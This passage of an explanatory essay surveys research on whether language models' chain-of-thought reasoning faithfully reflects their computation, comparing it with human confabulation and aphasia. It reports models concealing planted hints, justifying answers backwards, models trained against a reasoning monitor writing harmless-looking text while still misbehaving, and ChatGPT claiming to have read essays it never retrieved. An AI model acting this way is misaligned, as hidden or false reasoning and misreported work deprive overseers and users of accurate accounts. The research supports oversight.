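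By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the internal and written answers tended to be less closely aligned where reasoning improved accuracy more (*r* = −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and question set). One set of planning problems, ProsQA, strongly influenced this result, and the relationship was not statistically reliable when they compared ranks. On ProsQA, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model got 98.3 per cent of the answers right, but its internal and written answers agreed on only 32.9 per cent of steps.

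These findings can be reconciled, because a text can contain necessary intermediate steps even if the model assigns the answer a fairly high probability before writing it down. Someone adding a long column of figures may see what the total will be just before finishing, but still have needed the earlier subtotals. Li and colleagues' measure records when the final answer appears, so it could count such useful steps as mismatches. A hard task may therefore make the model do some of its work in the text without ensuring that the text shows when the model reached its conclusion.

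A task's difficulty also depends on the model. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. Boppana and colleagues found that answers to easier questions could generally be detected earlier in the reasoning of larger models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of its reasoning.

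The larger models probably already knew more of the answers. A test that one model can pass only by writing out its working may therefore not require that of its successor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought, which also suggests this. Developers who rely on a task being too hard to do without written working would have to test that again with each new model.

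## What does a model's written reasoning leave out?

A model's written reasoning may leave out a deciding factor in its answer, even if the model needed that reasoning to reach the answer. Readers can't find the omission from the text alone, because nobody knows everything that affected the answer. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves, much as the Lund group secretly swapped photographs, and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

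### Planting a hint

In a typical test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice. The first time, it gets only the question and chooses, say, C. The second time, the researchers add a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model now chooses B, they treat the hint as the likely cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the model stays with C or moves to D, they exclude the question because nothing suggests the model followed the hint.

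Suppose the model answers 100 questions in this way. It switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases:

acknowledgement rate = 10 / 40 = 25%

The other 60 questions don't affect the rate, so if a model rarely follows hints, its rate may depend on only a few answers.

Some of the 40 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Researchers can estimate how many from the switches to options that nobody hinted at. With four options, a model that abandons its first answer can move to the hinted option or to one of two others. Suppose it moved to one of those two on 12 questions, or about 6 for each. Then about 6 of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably chance as well:

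corrected rate = 10 / (40 − 6) ≈ 29%

This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. A model whose answers vary mainly between B and C would mostly switch between those two, so if the hint pointed to B, the correction would remove too few cases. The correction also assumes that the model really followed the hint in all 10 cases where it mentioned the hint.

### From a run of A's to a stolen answer key

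Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the answer was always A, then gave the prompt to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The pattern influenced the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations systematically failed to mention it. When such cues pointed to wrong answers, the models often wrote reasoning that supported those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 tasks. In a separate task, the models justified answers that matched social stereotypes without mentioning the stereotypes.

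Those were ordinary chat models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often, though the rates could still be low. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more, the model mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

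Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times in response to the five hints that added text to the prompt. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate.

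Young also used a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telling phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
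| A label attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and Claude disagreed most about the professor hint. The phrase search counted phrases like "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The models seem to have mentioned the professor almost every time, but often without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs to know.

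DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints in Young's test, nearly twice the 39 per cent that the Anthropic team had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. Young also did not correct for answers that switched by chance, although having the models always pick the most likely token should have reduced these switches. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on how a cue reaches the model. A figure such as 39 per cent therefore describes a model under one set of hints and one judge.

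Users who see only a model's final answer would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress these acknowledgements. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short summaries that leave out much of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

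Developers now also publish other measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, but none on hint tests. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to oversee. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI based its warning about GPT-6 Astra on *monitorability*, a measure of how useful the reasoning is for oversight. Neither measure is a substitute for an acknowledgement rate.

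### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A hint test shows that a model left something out, but not how it used the hint. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also traced how it used a suggested answer. They gave it a problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4.

The model wrote out a calculation with several steps, in which it gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. Barez and colleagues recount that the activations showed a different order. The model had started from the suggested 4 and divided it by 5 to find the cosine that would lead to it, then presented the result, 0.8, as a step towards the answer.

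This is worse than leaving out the hint, because someone who read only the reasoning would believe that the model had calculated the cosine and independently confirmed the user's suggestion. If the user's 4 had been a mistake, the model would have written a false check that supported it. The written 0.8 may still have affected the answer, since the next step multiplies it by 5, but the written explanation of where it came from is false.

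The traced problem shows that part of a chain of thought can depend on an answer the model already has, even when the chain of thought is written before the answer. One problem can't show how often this happens.

### Contradictory reasons without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for false justifications in answers to plain questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. For example, they asked whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Unless the areas are equal, one answer must be yes and the other no.

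The researchers built 7,400 such pairs about areas, dates, book lengths and similar facts, and had each model answer every question ten times. They looked for pairs where at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same. To rule out isolated mistakes, they counted a pair only if the model also leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions and its errors in the pair went in the same direction.

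In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, one of them called *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed. To support these answers, it gave release dates for *Puratchikkaaran* that ranged from 1987 to 2013. Further checks showed that the model couldn't identify the film's release date. Random guesses should have produced a yes about half the time, so the dates it gave were biased towards a yes.

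In other cases, the models changed the standard rather than the facts. One model used the area of the city proper to argue that a city was smaller, and a larger measurement to argue the opposite. Another claimed in one answer that American ZIP codes increase from east to west, and in the other that they increase from west to east.

The researchers think that in these cases the model was biased towards one answer and then found reasons for it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that these facts might then lead to the answer. In that case, the reasoning would accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. The researchers found that probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began, which counts against this second explanation. But as with other answers that can be decoded early, this doesn't prove that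 the bias produced the reasons.

Some contradictions did not involve invented reasons. The researchers examined 45 pairs by hand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. In 38 of them, the model gave the same reasoning both times in at least some answers but failed to reverse its yes or no. Extra reasoning did not always help. The reasoning version often declined to answer for lack of information when limited to about 1,000 tokens, but with 64,000 it declined far less often and sometimes invented grounds for an answer.

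In an earlier version of the study, 3 to 19 per cent of pairs counted as unfaithful, depending on the model. The researchers have since revised these rates downwards, and many of the original questions were ambiguous. The examples are therefore much better evidence that models sometimes justify contradictory answers than of how often they do. The models also answered each question in a separate conversation, so they couldn't have noticed the conflict.

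### How much does silence prove?

People also leave out influences when they explain their decisions. A man who says he chose a restaurant for its food may not mention that it was raining and the restaurant was close, but few listeners would call his explanation false. Most decisions depend on more factors than anyone could list. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect a model's reasoning to mention everything that affected its answer.

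A hint that changed the answer may seem too important to leave out, but a small push can change an answer when two options are close. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the size of the push. They told models from three open families that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On average, a hint raised the *log-odds* of the hinted answer by a roughly constant amount:

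log [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *s*

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint, *p*′ is the probability with it, and *s* is the strength of the push. In a hypothetical example, a hint has a strength of 1. If the hinted answer had a probability of 5 per cent, the hint raises it to about 13 per cent, and the model will probably keep its original answer. If the probability was 45 per cent, the hint raises it to about 69 per cent, and the model will probably switch. A hint test would count only the second case, although the hint was equally strong in both and, in the second, the model already had fairly good reasons for the hinted answer.

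When a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the hint may sometimes have only broken a near tie. A reader may still want to know about it. For example, a doctor who asks a model for an independent opinion needs to know if a colleague's guess in the prompt tipped the answer towards a diagnosis. Guo and colleagues also found that hints still influenced answers when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source. Models do sometimes mention weak cues, as when one small Qwen model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

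Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on how well the hint fits the rest of the reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to discuss, while a helpful hint may agree with what the model was about to write.

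Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They first ran the usual test on three small models. In at least 80 per cent of the switches, the reasoning did not mention the hint. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with dots, the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time for one combination of model and hint. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting a single step could change the answer in at least half of the cases they could test this way.

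These results show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but they don't show that the reasoning describes why the model chose that answer. Zaman and Srivastava report that other measures count many of the cases where the hint isn't mentioned as faithful. The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means.

They also tested whether silence comes from brevity. If a model leaves out a hint only because it can't mention everything, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They therefore had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance of finding at least one mention in *k* attempts:

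faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent for Gemma-3-4B at 16 attempts, but stayed below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. When the hint was a hidden label or a black square beside the suggested option, more attempts made little difference.

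The increase for Gemma is only partly reassuring, because the score can be high even when most answers leave out the hint. If 10 out of 100 answers mention it, the formula gives an 84 per cent chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts, but someone who asks a question once sees only one answer. The result does show that Gemma could mention the professor. By the same logic, the models' persistent failure to mention labels and black squares is harder to explain by brevity.

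Zaman and Srivastava's other argument rests on *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the part of a hint's effect on the answer that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when the text never mentioned the hint. For instance, a hint towards B might lead a model to write more about the evidence for B, and that text could then lead it to answer B. Each written step would help produce the answer, but the reader would not learn why the model had written more about the evidence for B.

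Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both positions fit the evidence, because a hint test measures how often the written reasoning fails to disclose a planted influence, not what share of the remaining text is false.

### Omission, false statements and ignorance

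A model can leave out a hint without writing anything untrue. *Would this change your answer?* distinguishes incomplete reasoning from false reasoning in cases where nobody planted a cue. In some cases, the reasoning gave a wrong cause, as when one model attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame. In others, the reasoning gave no wrong cause, but a reader still couldn't have predicted from it what the model would do.

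Haiku's 0.8 counts as a false statement because the model derived the number from the answer, but its text presented the number as a step towards the answer. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows the truth and means to mislead, and the traced activations don't show that this was true of Haiku. The model may instead have had no usable information about how it got the number, and researchers can't tell from the text alone whether that was the case.

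In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. One document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Both times it listed the same facts: Seki was an amateur astronomer, had discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar.

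Across 71 such reversals, the two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar as when a model gave the same answer twice (0.784 against 0.817, on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.140). The reasoning might therefore show what a model knows about the subject but not what decided its answer. However, the measure is biased towards that conclusion, because Jeripity Venkata first removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model would be most likely to give its reason. Also, only one version of the instructions warned that the document might contain errors, and this difference could have caused many of the reversals.

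The models' confidence ratings contained a little more information. For obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident when they had known the fact before seeing the document, but prior knowledge accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their ratings. This is weak evidence that the models had some self-knowledge.

Human confabulation combines a false statement with ignorance of the real cause, so omission alone doesn't resemble it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint without mentioning it, the model was more like the man who left out the rain, unless its reasoning also gave a false cause. The dates for *Puratchikkaaran* are closer to confabulation in the original medical sense, because the model filled a gap in its knowledge with invented facts, as patients with Korsakoff's syndrome fill gaps in their memory.

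Nisbett and Wilson's students are a closer match for the hint tests than the split-brain patient is, because a model has the hint in its text the whole time. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for naming Tide, so they knew about the cue but apparently not its effect. A model that mentions a professor and then argues for the professor's answer on other grounds may be in a similar position.

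But Nisbett and Wilson also asked their students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, and some then said they probably had. Young's procedure has no follow-up question, so it can't distinguish a model that would admit the hint's influence when asked from one that would consistently deny it.

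## Where does the comparison between speakers and models break down?

A student who says "Tide" because of a memorised word pair and a model that follows a hint can both give some other reason for their answer. These explanations may have different causes, though, and a finding about people helps explain models only if its cause is present in both.

### Many processes, one sentence

Barez and colleagues argue for the comparison in an appendix on human reasoning. Brains and language models both do many things at once, but an explanation has to be given one word at a time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the eight times table and work out the division at the same time. A readable explanation will probably mention only one of these. People likewise turn parallel activity in the brain into a single story about why they did something.

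This explains why speakers and models leave things out, but not why they say false things. An incomplete account of 24 ÷ 3 could still truthfully mention the times table. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by describing a carried 1, it added a step that researchers couldn't find in the computation they had traced.

Barez and colleagues also compare the brain's reaction to errors with models' ability to correct some of their own. They suggest that a model could predict where its reasoning is heading and compare the prediction with what it does next, but they warn that this monitoring could be as fallible as the reasoning it checks. They call the analogy with split-brain patients speculative, and they don't claim that models think like people.

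### Words that stay available

Speech fades immediately, and people soon forget the exact wording. Garrett's speaker couldn't look back at "he left it and forgot it behind" to see where the verbs had gone wrong. A model's earlier words remain in its input exactly as written, so a model is more like someone working on paper than someone talking.

When a model repeats its own arithmetic mistake, forgetting can't be the cause, because the text it wrote is still available to it. But it may still fail to use that text, just as some models overlooked the loss of half their reasoning. Explanations of human errors that depend on fading memory therefore don't apply to models, but those that depend on attention might, although "attention" in a language model refers to a mathematical operation, not a limited supply of concentration.

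The written words can also help a model in ways that have little to do with their meaning. Barez and colleagues cite work by Jacob Pfau and others in which models could solve problems they had otherwise failed if they first wrote a row of dots. The dots helped most when training closely guided the models in using them. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but they had not trained their model to use them. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

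An "um" may give a speaker time to plan, but the speaker doesn't read it back or store anything in it. A model can store information in the activations for any token, so a chain of thought can be useful even if it reads like nonsense. The fact that a chain of thought helps a model is therefore weaker evidence that the text is meaningful than it would be for notes that help a person.

### Explanations learned from people

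Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues against treating a model's explanation as a self-report. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again, generating text one token at a time to suit the new request. A true account of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind it. Sarkar argues that if the model can't consult these, its explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still generated like any other output.

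Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. The danger is that users treat them as a second opinion. Lawyers in New York who had used ChatGPT to find legal cases asked it whether one of them was real. It answered that it was, and they submitted a brief citing cases that didn't exist.

The argument is strongest as a warning about what users should assume, but it fails as a proof that models can't explain themselves, for two reasons. First, a person's explanation also comes from running the same brain again, so a second run doesn't rule out access to the first. Second, a model's later passes can use activations from earlier ones. In the experiments with injected concepts, some reports did depend on those activations, though unreliably.

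An explanation can also be accurate without any such access. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, discusses a model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers traced the computation and found that it passed through a representation of Texas. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would be right. But in Šekrst's view, it would not have consulted its computation to write this. Its ability to answer such questions and its ability to explain the answers both come from text by people who think of Texas in between, so the explanation happens to match the computation. Šekrst points out that nothing guarantees this match, and that later training could end it.

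Nisbett and Wilson argue that people also borrow explanations from shared beliefs about what causes behaviour. But those beliefs are about people, and others have had many chances to correct them. Someone who says they carried the 1 when adding learned that description together with the method. A model learns the same description but may not learn the method. Borrowed explanations should therefore be wrong more often for models, at least on tasks that models and people do differently.

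Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe a case where the borrowing is easy to see. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would judge them, it replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". It then praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had not written. When she objected, it said it could usually open articles on one website but not another. This was also misleading, because it had not read the articles on either site.

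An editor who had skipped the essays would have known they hadn't read them, so their confession would be good evidence. ChatGPT's confession was just text that suited the conversation, so it needed checking as much as the original claim.

Stone and Stojnić use slips of the tongue to show that a model's statements can be false even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. If someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, the sentence is false, even though the speaker never meant to talk about rats. Words keep their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker intended, and they argue that the same applies to a chatbot's words. Researchers can therefore compare a model's account of its reasoning with its computation without first deciding whether it has a mind.

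### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Training can change how closely a model's reasoning text matches its computation. Rewarding only correct answers does not score the reasoning itself, but Šekrst reports that in the hint experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, it at first made models more likely to disclose the hints they used. The improvement soon levelled off. According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model.

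Developers can also reward the reasoning itself, which is riskier. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. The penalty depended on what the models wrote, so they could avoid it by changing the text without changing their behaviour.

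Training a model to give answers that people like can also change its chain of thought, even if nobody means to train the reasoning. This is because the same weights produce the chain of thought and the final answer. Šekrst takes this point from Korbak and colleagues, who list it among the ways developers could lose a readable chain of thought.

Developers have to measure faithfulness before they can reward it. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies between models' answers and their explanations. This only partly worked, and on complex problems the models often went back to explanations that sounded right but did not describe what caused their answers.

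People feel similar pressure. A child who gets into trouble for saying "because I felt like it" will learn to give more acceptable reasons, though they may not be truer. But nobody can read a child's private thoughts, score them and adjust the child's brain to match the scores, thousands of times over. People also change less abruptly than a model can between versions, so research on how well people know their reasons may stay roughly valid for decades, while a measurement of one model may not hold after its next round of training.

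### Running the same model twice

The real cause of a model's answer is far easier to investigate than the real cause of a person's, even though a person's own account may often be better. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't return a student to the moment before they learned the word pairs to see whether they would have named Tide anyway, but researchers using a hint test can run the identical model with and without the hint. They can also change a model's activations in the middle of a sentence, as in the "bread" experiment, whereas the Lund group could change only what speakers heard.

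Researchers can delete a reasoning step to test whether the model used it, but the result can be ambiguous. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the model may be behaving unpredictably because the edited text is so unlike anything it would write. If the answer stays the same, another route through the network may have taken over from the one that normally uses the step. Barez and colleagues add that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

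### Damaged models and aphasia

Some researchers have looked for deeper similarities by damaging language models and comparing the results with aphasia. If brains and models organise language similarly, damage might cause similar problems.

Speakers and models match most closely when naming pictures. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a model in the right way could reproduce the whole mix of errors that an individual stroke survivor made. The main exception was real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat". The model produced these much less often than the patients who made them most.

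A patient and a model can make a similar mix of errors but fail on different pictures, so Yang and colleagues compared the two picture by picture. As described earlier, six of the eight types of response matched, all but the two they had tied to sound. Before the damage, a picture's difficulty for the model correlated only weakly with its difficulty for patients (0.13). The damage raised the correlation to about 0.5.

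Other details fit less well. When failures to respond are excluded, the patients' most common type of error never matched the model's. Long words were hard for both, but patients tended to garble them, while the model tended to give no answer or an unrelated invented word. Patients also recover over time. Among 68 people tested at least four times, improvement in naming did not reliably go with less noise in the damaged model that best matched each person, although most improvements were small.

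*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more striking success with longer passages. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as patients do in AphasiaBank, a standard collection of recordings. They then disabled *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention side by side in each layer. A classifier trained on patients' speech ranked the heads by how much disabling each one made the text resemble aphasia. The researchers disabled more and more heads until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50 per cent, then restored any they hadn't needed to disable.

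The experiment covered seven models, two tasks and three targets: aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. It worked in 38 of the 42 combinations. With 101 heads disabled, one Llama model could produce only fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", but still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

When the researchers tried the Broca and Wernicke versions of the model on other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, whereas people with Broca's aphasia usually still have it when they start a different story. Switching a single head back on while the model read the prompt usually removed the aphasia-like speech, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were machine-like gibberish and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech. The two types of damage also overlapped, typically sharing 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller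 set.

A second method worked better on new prompts. The researchers had models read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. When they added the difference to an undamaged model's activations, at least one of two experts recognized the intended type of speech in about two-thirds of the answers that weren't gibberish. But the model may simply have learned what aphasic speech is like and be imitating it.

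Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, didn't search for damage that looked like aphasia. They set a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights in one part of a model to zero, repeated this across the layers of five small models, and recorded what happened. Another language model checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and did the same for 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but not in human proportions:

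| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Fluent but empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The human figures include 1,000 texts from people without aphasia, and the model figures include some from undamaged models. The loops come partly from the method, because always choosing the most likely token encourages repetition.

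The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that experts had checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found that some kinds of damage resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but the differences were much larger than the similarities. They conclude that the human types of aphasia probably depend on how people learn and process language, rather than arising in any language system that is damaged.

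The two studies of longer passages are compatible because they tested different things. One searched for any combination of disabled heads that could produce aphasia-like text, and a long enough search has a good chance of finding one. The other measured the usual effects of damage. The picture-naming study is better evidence of shared organisation than either, because Yang and colleagues predicted which errors would match and then compared individual pictures. Even so, it supports a similarity only in how people and models choose words. None of these studies had a damaged model explain its own output, so they can't show whether models' accounts of their reasons are as accurate as people's.

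### Which inferences hold up

Findings about people can be a good source of predictions about models if those predictions could turn out to be wrong. Yang and colleagues predict that a model with an added component trained on speech should start to make sound errors on the same pictures as patients. If a model trained only on text also made these errors, that would be evidence against their account of two separate stages.

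According to Nisbett and Wilson, people tend to overlook causes that seem too trivial to matter. Researchers could also test whether models do this by planting two hints that influence a model's answer equally, one that sounds like a good reason and one that doesn't, and checking whether the model's reasoning omits the trivial one more often. People's explanations should get worse after a delay because people forget, but a delay alone should affect a model's explanations less if the whole conversation is still in its input.

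Other inferences are mistakes whatever the experiments find. Confabulation in the full human sense requires a sincere belief, so the text of a model's false explanation isn't enough to show that the model is confabulating. Similarly, if disabling a few heads breaks a model's grammar, that doesn't make those heads its version of Broca's area, the brain region traditionally linked to Broca's aphasia. Roll and colleagues warn against equating parts of a model with parts of the brain, and the researchers who disabled the heads don't assume such a match either.

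People's explanations are unreliable too, but that doesn't justify trusting models as much as people. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard. First, in important matters, others can check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Second, training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its reasoning, and people don't normally go through anything comparable. Third, it is acceptable for researchers to examine a model's activations, whereas it would be wrong to examine a person's thoughts by force. The last two reasons depend on what models are, but the first depends on how people use them, since users could also check a model's claims against documents.

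What a model says about its work can be useful even though its computation is unlike human thought. Sarkar points out that people rarely explain themselves in terms of neurons, and their explanations still serve everyday needs. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and can check the model's explanation against the formula itself.
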